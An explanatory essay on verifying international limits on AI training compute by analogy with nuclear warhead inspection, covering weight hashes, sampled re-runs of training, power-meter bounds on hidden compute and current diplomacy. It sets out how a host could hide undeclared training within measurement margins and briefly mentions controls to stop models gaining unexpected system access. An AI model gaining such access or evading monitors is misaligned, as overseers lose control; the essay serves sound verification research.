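A gateway on a data centre's cables records the data going in and out, but not how much computing the chips have done. Their electricity use is better evidence, because every operation takes energy. A power meter outside the chips is the nearest equivalent in computing to a radiation detector outside a warhead's container. The reading alone would prove little, since a host could attribute any amount of electricity to legitimate work. The inspector also has to check that the declared work is real and that it accounts for the electricity the site used.

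### Snapshots of a model in training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check AI training under a treaty by re-running samples of it. Software built into each accelerator would pause the chip at random moments and hash the part of the model's weights held in its memory, while the host would store the weights. The chip could keep the hash until an inspector came to read it, so a site with no outside connection could still take part.

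The weights identify the training run, because a different run would practically never arrive at the same millions of numbers. The starting settings, the program and the order of the training data determine their values almost entirely. The host would therefore keep a training transcript containing the settings, the data in order, and complete copies of the weights saved at intervals. For every hash an inspector found, the host would have to produce a transcript that led to it.

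Inspectors would choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. A host that didn't want inspectors in the building could remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site.

The sample can be small because a large run uses many chips. Suppose a host with 50,000 accelerators performs 10²⁶ forbidden operations in 90 days, which takes the full capacity of about 26 percent of the chips. Shavit assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, so nearly every chip in the run would hold at least one snapshot of it. Eight randomly chosen chips would have a 91 percent chance of including one from the run. Spreading the work over a longer time would lower the chance of detection by less than 5 percent, and spreading it over more chips would raise that chance.

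A snapshot is incriminating only if the chip took it after the run passed the threshold. A run that stops just over the threshold would probably leave no such snapshot, so Shavit's guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the threshold. To be confident of catching a run of 10²⁶ operations, the parties would have to set the threshold at 5 × 10²⁵ and inspect about 17 chips instead of eight. Honest hosts could then use only half the operations they could have used otherwise.

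The scheme also needs software on the accelerators that the host cannot alter, which brings back the problem of trusting the chips. In the 2025 version by Baker and colleagues, the inspector doesn't have to rely on anything the accelerators report. Re-runs of sampled work show that the declared work is real, and sensors outside the chips show whether it accounts for what the site consumed.

### One check in order

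Before training, the host generates the model's starting weights from a short random seed by a public method, so that it cannot present a partly trained model as a new one. It also gives the inspector hash commitments to the settings and the order of the data. During the run, it saves complete copies of the weights at regular intervals and commits to each one.

After the period ends, the inspector picks some of the intervals at random. The host takes the weights from the start and end of each chosen interval, along with the data and code, to a computing facility that both sides trust. The facility hashes these files and checks that the hashes match the commitments.

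The facility then loads the starting weights, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the copy the host recorded. If the difference is within an agreed tolerance, the interval passes this test.

Baker and colleagues explain that the inspector needs to reproduce the result and also to know that nobody could practically have made the record without doing the work. They list extra tests for this, such as checking that the order of the data is verifiably random and that the model does unusually well on the data it saw most recently. These tests rest on experience, not proof, and researchers have already defeated an early version of the re-run method. One of the best tests, random data order, doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, which happens in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

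Shavit suggests that inspectors could keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity, because a host that did not know every test would hesitate to cheat. A military host would probably refuse, because its experts could not certify a secret test.

Once the chosen intervals pass their checks, the facility counts the operations in the declared work and compares that work with the sensor readings. The total has to be below the limit, and the declared work has to account for what the site consumed. The facility reports a single pass or fail for the whole period, because separate results for each interval would let the inspector learn where in a run something had gone wrong. It then erases its memory.

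The commitments could also disclose information that the light does not. An inspector who received 400 hashes for one run and 4,000 for another could guess which was longer, so the host should hand over the same number every period, filling the spare places with random data. Shavit's version might also require the host to disclose how far the weights moved between saved copies, to help the inspector choose which intervals to test. That would show how the training was going, so a host with a classified run would do better to insist that the intervals be chosen purely at random.

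### Repeating a run exactly

The re-run needs a tolerance because two computers rarely produce exactly the same weights. Baker and colleagues explain that different chip models round numbers differently, and that even a single chip can behave slightly differently from one run to the next. The parties can remove the difference between chip models by using the same type of accelerator in the facility as at the site. Baker and colleagues think engineers could remove the random variation at low cost when a finished model is answering questions. In training, however, small differences build up step by step. In some experiments, these differences were still small compared with the signs of a false record, but the experiments tested only a few ways of cheating.

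If re-runs reproduced results exactly, the device would be much simpler. The facility could hash its own result and compare the hash with the host's commitment, and the parties wouldn't have to negotiate a tolerance or worry about what might be hidden within it.

### How many re-runs are enough?

If an inspector re-runs *k* records at random and finds nothing wrong, the formula for challenging records at the gateway gives 95 percent confidence that the share of false records is below about 3/*k*. That limit is 6 percent for 50 re-runs and 1 percent for 300.

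Suppose a host declares a run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations and divides it into 10,000 intervals. A facility with 1,000 accelerators working at 40 percent of their peak speed would need about six hours to re-run each interval, so re-running 50 intervals would take 13 days and 300 would take 78. Shorter intervals would make each re-run faster but require more saved copies of the weights. If each copy took up two terabytes, 10,000 copies would need 20,000 terabytes of storage.

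A large site has to account for most of its chips' time, so the sample also has to include work other than the training run, such as answering intelligence analysts' questions. Shavit points out that the host would need transcripts even for small training runs, because a hash of one chip's weights doesn't show how large the run was.

### Comparing the work with the readings

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to compare declared work with sensor readings. The simplest uses the meters only to count the hours each chip was active, and compares these with the minimum hours an efficient operator would need for the declared work. A more direct method converts the measured energy into a number of operations. The inspector could also check that power use over time follows the pattern the declared work should produce.

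None of these is exact. An accelerator may achieve anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 90 percent of its peak speed, depending on the task and the software. Even the weather has an effect. When Meta trained Llama 3, it noticed speed varying by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. An honest host with slow software might be unable to explain all its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector could help such a host run more efficiently, which is reasonable for a company but hard to imagine at a rival's military site.

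Chips also repeat some calculations during training, because this can be quicker than fetching a stored result. A meter's reading includes the energy used for these repeats. The treaty would therefore be easier to check if it limited the total number of operations the hardware performed, not only the distinct ones the training method requires.

### What a power reading can rule out

Baker later worked with two colleagues to estimate how much undeclared computing a power meter could miss. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, treat a chip's energy use as the sum of two parts:

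energy = (energy per operation × number of operations) + overhead

The overhead includes cooling and the power that a chip draws when idle. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the data sit in memory, and the chip's voltage, which rises with its clock speed. The meter measures only the total, so the same reading could come from a few high-energy operations or many low-energy ones.

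Kimpson and colleagues assume that nobody can falsify the meter and that the declared work really ran, which re-runs would have to establish. They also assume that the inspector has confirmed the number format of the declared work. They then calculate the most undeclared work that could fit inside the remaining uncertainty:

hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in the energy of the declared work + uncertainty in the overhead) / lowest energy per hidden operation

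The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The result, β, is the hidden work as a share of what the machine could do at peak speed in the declared format. β* is the highest value of β across all amounts of declared work.

The researchers measured the quantities in the formula on an Nvidia A100, an older accelerator than the H100. Its peak speed is 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and each operation in the tests took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Suppose the declared work takes up 42 percent of the peak. In one second, it could use anything from 144 to 287 joules, a difference of 143. The overhead adds another 41 joules of uncertainty, for a total of 184. The least energy-intensive operation they measured took about 0.51 picojoules, so 184 joules could power about 360 trillion undeclared operations. That is 1.16 times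 the chip's peak, which is the worst case (β* = 1.16).

The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work might use 8-bit numbers, which the A100 processes twice as fast. Kimpson and colleagues think that training a leading model would very likely use 16-bit numbers. If the inspector knew that any hidden work used them, the worst case would fall to 0.66.

A real host might not achieve the worst case, since the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work would all have to use as little energy as possible at the same time. The researchers therefore also compared pairs of runs that used the same total energy, one honest and one with undeclared work. The undeclared work reached 0.41 of the chip's capacity, and the meter reading would not have raised an alarm. The true maximum for that chip and those assumptions is between 0.41 and 1.16, and even the lower figure is poor for a device meant to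 enforce a limit.

### Narrowing the uncertainty

If the inspector re-runs the declared work on the same type of chip and measures the energy used, most of the uncertainty about how much energy the work needs disappears, and the worst case falls from 1.16 to 0.34. But if the inspector doesn't know the clock speed at which the host's chips ran, re-running the work makes little difference, and the worst case stays at about 1.

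Inspectors cannot yet confirm the clock speed of somebody else's chips. Kimpson and colleagues mention three possible methods: the chips could report it securely, the site could fix it by policy, or an antenna beside the racks could detect it. Researchers have used magnetic signals from accelerators to work out the design of the model running on them, so the host would have good reason to object to the antenna, which would need its own information barrier.

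The next reduction depends on what the hidden work is. The operations that used the least energy in the tests were multiplications by zero, which compute nothing useful. When Kimpson and colleagues measured parts of a real language model, each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, and the worst case fell to 0.071. It fell to 0.059 if the inspector could also assume the chips had been running throughout, which narrows the range of possible overheads. The 2.53-picojoule figure comes from only two arrangements of one model's components, and the researchers say it isn't a minimum for all useful computing. A cautious inspector would not rely on it without many more measurements.

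The tests have other limits. The researchers could not control the clock speed, and they read the energy from a counter inside the chip. A meter on the power cable would also have picked up losses in the power supply. They assumed the facility's chips would match the host's to within 0.05 picojoules per operation. With a mismatch of 0.2, which they consider possible between chips from different manufacturers, the figure of 0.34 would rise to about 0.54. They measured individual chips and did not extend the calculation to a whole data centre.

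### The margin on a limit of 10²⁶

For a rough idea of what these shares mean for a treaty, suppose that they also held for a site full of H100s, at 10¹⁵ operations per second each. Over 90 days, the most hidden work that the inspector could not rule out would be:

| What the inspector can establish | Share of capacity | 10,000 accelerators | 50,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁶ |
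| Also its energy cost, at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Also that hidden work costs as much as the language model tested | 0.071 | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Also that the chips ran throughout | 0.059 | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |

The inspector has to add this margin to the declared run, because the hidden work might have gone into the same model. At the smaller site, the device could pass a declared run of at most 10²⁵ operations with the simplest check and 9.5 × 10²⁵ with the strictest. At the larger site, the checks in the first two rows are useless because the margin alone exceeds the limit, while the strictest check would allow a declared run of up to 7.7 × 10²⁵.

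False records add to the margin. After fifty successful re-runs, the inspector could not rule out that 6 percent of the records were false. At the larger site, those records could hide up to another 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 16-bit, which would leave room for a declared run of about 5.4 × 10²⁵. Three hundred successful re-runs would raise that last figure to about 7.3 × 10²⁵.

This uncertainty grows in proportion to the energy measured, because it comes from not knowing what each joule was used for. A longer measurement therefore makes it larger, whereas random meter errors average out. If the treaty counted a running total over twelve months, the strictest check would leave a margin of uncertainty of about 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations at the larger site, nearly the whole limit. At a site with more than about 54,000 accelerators, no declared run could pass, however small.

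The method is therefore best at catching a site that devotes a large part of its capacity to an undeclared run. Baker and colleagues similarly think that off-chip devices in general suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly small share of undeclared computing. For a very large site, the parties would have to raise the limit, divide the site into sections with separate meters and no fast connections between them, or find a better measurement than power.

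### A computing facility that both sides trust

Re-runs would need mutually trusted computing infrastructure, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order" and list among the things that governments would have to start developing early. Shavit mentions the US Census Bureau's secure research centres, where outside researchers analyse confidential data, as a similar idea, though those researchers are not working for a rival state.

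The facility would have no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. Shavit suggests that a trusted third party could run it or that both sides could oversee it together. Baker and colleagues propose a division of labour that needs no third party. The inspector supplies, guards and operates the computers, and so has reason to believe the results. The host controls the room, checks every message that leaves, blocks radio signals, watches the screens and searches people on their way out. If the inspector hid a transmitter in a server, its signal would still have to get through the host's walls.

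The inspector's chips could be compromised, because a close re-run needs the same type of accelerator the host uses, and the host may have influence over its manufacturer. Baker and colleagues suggest asking the host to convert its program so that it also runs on chips the inspector trusts, and checking that the results roughly agree. Simulating the host's accelerator in software would avoid the suspect chip, but an expert they interviewed estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times.

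A military would be reluctant to send anything to a building in a neutral country, even though that might seem the obvious location. Sampling limits how much of the training data leaves the site, but it doesn't protect the model, because every re-run starts from a complete copy of the weights. The host would have to bring that copy even to check one interval in 10,000. A copy from late in the run would be almost as useful to a thief as the finished model, and the host would have to protect it on the journey as well as in the building.

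The facility could instead be inside the host's secure site, since Baker and colleagues allow for trusted chips in either place. The weights and data would never leave the perimeter, and the host's guards would control entry. A classified run would probably need this arrangement, although it would revive the dispute over who opens the equipment last.

The parties could choose the servers at random and seal the room between checks, as in warhead inspections, but this would cost more. Destroying the equipment after each use is feasible for a barrier with four circuit boards but would be expensive for a computing facility. Baker and colleagues quote $30,000 for an H100, so the accelerators alone for a 1,000-chip facility would cost $30 million. The host might agree to destroy only the parts that could retain data, if its experts were sure they had identified all of them.

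The power meters would have to connect to this room too. The total energy a site uses in 90 days is a good indication of its capacity, and a minute-by-minute record would show when training started and stopped. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors examine the meters only on site and under supervision. If the meter's total went straight to the computers in the room, they could compare it with the re-run work before showing the result, and nobody would need to see the total.

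## What the warhead and computing cases share, and where they differ

The four main warhead devices and the three proposals for training runs can be compared on the same points, though the warhead devices are much further developed.

| Device | What it measures | Reference | What the inspector sees | Basis of trust | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMS/IB | Gamma rays and neutrons from a plutonium core | Public limits on six attributes | A red or green light for each attribute | Tests in open mode, one-way data barrier | Measured one classified component before Russian visitors in 2000 |
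| TRIS | Gamma-ray spectrum | Stored template | Match or no match | Welded case, hashes, signed template | Tests on American weapons and components |
| UK–Norway barrier | Ratio of plutonium isotopes | Agreed minimum ratio | Red or green light | Joint design, published software | Laboratory tests on plutonium |
| Bubble detectors | Neutrons passing through an item | A reference warhead | Counts that should be close to a public total | Simple physics, inspector's random choice | Laboratory test on metal cubes |
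| Guarantee processors | Operations on each accelerator | Public compute limit | Signed statement | Open design, random checks of finished devices | Design only |
| Data-centre gateway | Data crossing the site's boundary | Host's declared records | List of hashes | Both sides check the output | Software simulation |
| Power meters and re-runs | Energy used, and samples of the work | Host's declared records | Pass or fail | Meters outside the chips, shared computing facility | Measurements on single chips |

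In both fields, two parties that distrust each other must accept a single output, and the hardest part to agree on is usually the electronics that produce it. The most useful remedy in both is for the inspector to choose at random, after the host has prepared, among copies of a barrier, sets of detectors or stretches of training.

Both fields also need a trusted reference, and a recent experiment shows how a bad one can defeat a good sensor. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU while it trained models, ran finished ones or sat idle. He used a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the current in a cable passing through it. A program learned the patterns of only the permitted work, running finished models and sitting idle. It then flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training,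 including training he had disguised in five ways. When it monitored the current continuously, it caught all 188 episodes in which the GPU switched between declared work and hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

These results are much better than those researchers got when they tried to use power readings to limit the amount of hidden work. But they depended entirely on the recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time that the chip was idle, which the parties would notice at once. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could miss later training and still raise no alarm on declared work, which is the same problem that the first trusted warhead poses.

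The test also treated all training as forbidden, but a classified site with permission to train below 10²⁶ operations would need a device that measured the amount of training. If every chip produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour, so the inspector would have to look for alarms from many chips at once.

### Thirty years without a customer

Kütt and Glaser judged in 2019 that no information barrier was yet viable. They thought distrust of the electronics had also kept warhead measurements out of arms control. Work published since does not seem to change their verdict. Sandia's 2024 version of TRIS is a redesign, and the inspectors at the 2022 NuDiVe exercise worked with a mock weapon. Neither gave a foreign inspector confidence in a measurement of a real warhead.

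Information barriers probably went unused as much because no treaty required them as because of problems with the electronics. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviews how the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, checked limits on their deployed weapons. They relied on satellites, radar that tracked missile tests and, under some treaties, inspections that mostly involved simple measurements. Nobody needed to establish what was inside a warhead. Even the neutron counts under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed no barrier. When Russia finished the AVNG in 2009, there was no inspection regime to use it in.

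Doubts about verification can also stop governments from agreeing to a limit. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the parties would have needed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, proposed three a year, and Washington asked for seven. They disagreed about other things too, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

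Something similar may have discouraged governments from trying to limit every warhead. Nobody used the barriers because there was no treaty, and none would have been ready for one because people distrusted the electronics. It is hard to say which mattered more, because only negotiators could have decided how much trust was enough, and they never had to. Engineers now building devices for AI also have no treaty to build them for.

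### An object and a process

A warhead gives off radiation for as long as it exists, so an inspector who doubts a result can ask to measure it again next month. An arithmetic operation leaves a little heat and perhaps a tiny change in a model's weights. Once a training run is over, the inspector has only the host's records and whatever instruments captured during the run. The measuring device therefore has to be in place before training starts and stay among the host's machines for months, whereas a warhead measurement takes minutes or hours and the equipment can then be removed.

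Timing also matters more for computing. Fifty thousand H100s at full speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in 23 days. If they started just after a quarterly test, they would finish 67 days before the next one. Inspectors who find an undeclared warhead can still demand its destruction, but a model is a file, and nobody could prove that the host had deleted every copy. Daley writes that detecting a forbidden run only after somebody has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He wants evidence during training and a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity. But more frequent tests would reveal more about the host's schedule, just as repeated questions about any secret number reveal more about that number.

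Computing gives the inspector one advantage, because large runs need thousands of specialised chips from a small number of manufacturers. A verified chip count therefore puts an upper limit on the computing a site could have done. Governments are already interested in tracking chips for their own purposes. According to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed a bill that would make the US Commerce Department require location tracking for exported advanced chips, and a companion version is in the Senate's annual defence bill. This tracking would help Washington find its own exports, but it would not give Beijing a count of American chips or cover chips that China makes itself.

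### Sites that nobody declared

A barrier can check only what the host presents to it. Baker describes how the IAEA's older system concentrated on facilities that governments had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system considerably. The weapons programmes that the system missed all ended, or came to light, before they produced a weapon.

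The IAEA now looks for secret sites by combining its own information with voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, which have satellites and spies. It then investigates suspicious places. Inspectors investigate much more often in countries that have accepted an Additional Protocol, an agreement that makes such visits politically easier.

The same approach could work for data centres, up to a point. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them would need about seven megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 6,000 American homes. Inspectors might find such a building using satellite images or electricity grid data, but they could not easily distinguish it from an ordinary data centre or a factory without visiting. They would need the right to visit, and a government might refuse at a military base. It might be more willing to accept a visit if the chip count gave only a yes-or-no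 answer.

Splitting a run across several companies or countries creates a different difficulty, because inspectors might know about every site and still not realise that the sites were working on the same run. Daley calls this a problem of accounting and attribution.

### A limit that wears out

Four kilograms of plutonium will be as useful to a weapon designer in ten years as they are today, but a fixed compute limit will allow more capable models as training methods improve.

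Baker suggests updating the threshold so that it continues to cover high-risk development. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. After three years, the parties would have to lower a limit of 10²⁶ operations to 1.25 × 10²⁵ to keep the same effect. Fifty thousand H100s could reach the original limit in 90 days with 26 percent of their capacity, and the new one with about 3 percent. The host would then have to account for 97 percent of its chips' time instead of 74 percent. Even the strictest check with power meters could not rule out a violation, because its margin of about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations at a site of that size would be larger than the limit. Lowering the threshold therefore makes it harder to verify, and newer chips that increase the host's capacity would add to the difficulty.

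Developers can also improve a finished model's results by letting it do more computing on each question, which Daley notes can add new capabilities without another training run. A limit on training would not cover this, and a limit on all computing would affect everything else the site does. He still considers monitoring training compute defensible in the near term, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is ready. He treats it as a warning indicator that will have to change as the technology does.

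### Can preparation solve it?

Baker argues that, with enough preparation, each of the main obstacles would become no worse than one that nuclear negotiators managed.

On secrecy, he points out that nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities were, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. They also allowed inspectors and equipment close to sensitive things. On cost, his rough calculations suggest that inspecting large data centres would be no more expensive or disruptive than the inspections states accept under the nuclear non-proliferation regime. Where governments have no precedent for inspection, they could begin with a weak system, since all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. Non-proliferation inspectors started with research reactors before they covered all of a country's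 nuclear facilities, and the two superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

The most important preparations would be for engineers to develop secure, affordable ways of checking hardware that protect private data, and for governments to set up an incomplete system with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly. Baker also found no known major failure in the strongest system for each of three groups of nuclear treaties. Each system had faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating and had detected them all. That record is encouraging, although it would not include undetected cheating.

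The precedents are weaker for a classified training run. Inspectors counted missiles and measured civil nuclear material, but they did not need to certify a secret quantity inside a military programme. The closest nuclear equivalent is the information barrier, which no treaty has used. Baker's conclusion also depends on somebody developing the devices, and that has proved difficult. He acknowledges that governments would probably accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI is a lower priority for them, though that might change if the risks became more pressing.

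### Daley's feedback loop

Daley doubts that negotiators can deal with the obstacles separately, because easing one can make another worse. He imagines an agreement between the United States and China under which each would have to declare any training run above a threshold and let the other monitor it. Each would get warning of the other's progress without having to stop its own.

Daley starts with an argument by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman about why arms control is rare. A state needs to see enough to know that its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a war. The problem is worst when permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos, which are easy to recognise from outside, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley puts AI computing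 between silos and fermenters. A training cluster is a large installation, but the same chips can serve customers, analyse intelligence and train a military model.

He then draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification for the point that measurements alone never settle how much verification is enough. During the arguments over a test ban, for example, scientists knew that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of the ban stressed the assumptions that made this easy, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be in practice and what would happen to a state that was caught.

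Together these produce a feedback loop. A host that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves the inspector less certain. Domestic opponents use that uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof, and meeting it requires more access, which makes the host more fearful. Better AI speeds this up because it helps the inspector both detect cheating and extract secrets from whatever the inspector collects.

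A device that shows the result of one fixed test with a single light could weaken the loop at its first step, because inspectors could gain assurance without the host exposing more. Daley wants something similar, which he calls filterability. It would separate evidence of compliance from everything else an inspector might learn, and let the host check what the inspector collected and kept. He considers it unproven that monitoring of advanced AI computing could achieve this against a state. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but does not think it settles the question.

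Baker's history offers a reply, though only a partly convincing one. Nuclear negotiators faced pressure to protect secrets, make inspections effective and limit costs all at once, and they still reached agreements. After Iraq, doubts about the inspections led to stronger ones instead of a collapse. But the stronger inspections applied mainly to countries that had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and a classified AI site is more like a weapons laboratory. Daley gives no estimate of how strong his loop is, so his argument is better evidence of a risk than of a likely failure.

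His more serious objection to Baker concerns motive. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the leading state would have little reason to give its rival warning, and better devices would not change that. Baker sets aside the other reasons negotiations might fail, while Daley assumes that both sides want an agreement.

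### What a rival can learn from outside

A device controls only its own output, and Daley warns that a rival could combine even a very narrow result with electricity use, satellite images, job advertisements, scientific papers and supply chain movements. Chip shortages and breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing is. The host also has to consider what future AI systems could extract from data that a rival stores today.

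Suppose a rival estimates from a satellite image of a site's cooling equipment that the site holds about 50,000 H100s, which could perform 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the device then shows that no run reached 10²⁶, the rival learns that about three-quarters of the site's capacity went to other work or stood idle, which the image could not show. At a site with 10,000 H100s working in 16-bit, the same result would tell the rival nothing new, because the chips could not have reached 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

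The inspector's prior knowledge is less of a problem with warheads, because outside observers can see little of what is in a sealed container. For a training run, the host's experts would have to certify that the device's output reveals no secrets even when combined with everything the inspector might already know, and they could only guess at much of that.

The outside data would also help the inspector find undeclared sites. A host can't easily hide its electricity use from a rival estimating its capacity while leaving it visible to one checking for cheating.

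### Where governments stand

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks, but they have not publicly discussed a compute limit. They held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese account). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announcement did not make clear which incidents would justify using the channel or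 what each side would disclose.

Even this modest arrangement depends on rules and procedures that the two countries may not have. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo said that both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents, and then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that September's limited results might already be close to the most that the relationship could allow.

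On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but warned that they should have "no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later, the US restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

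Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Trump told NBC that both favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). A device that counts operations could not check whether they keep that promise. There seem to have been no reports of a separate round of the dialogue in November.

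The voluntary White House accord with US AI companies does not cover compute either. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to stop models from gaining unexpected access to computer systems.

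No government seems to have announced a pilot of a device for verifying training compute. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on the technology. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools are not ready, and that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

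Daley thinks joint testing should begin before governments settle their negotiating positions. His model is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system for the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests. The treaty has not entered into force, but its sensor network is operating. Work on AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with parallel national or unofficial exercises to find out what a device detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. Britain and Norway went from starting their first design to a mock inspection in about two years by measuring cobalt instead of plutonium. A small training run on public data could similarly stand in for a classified one.
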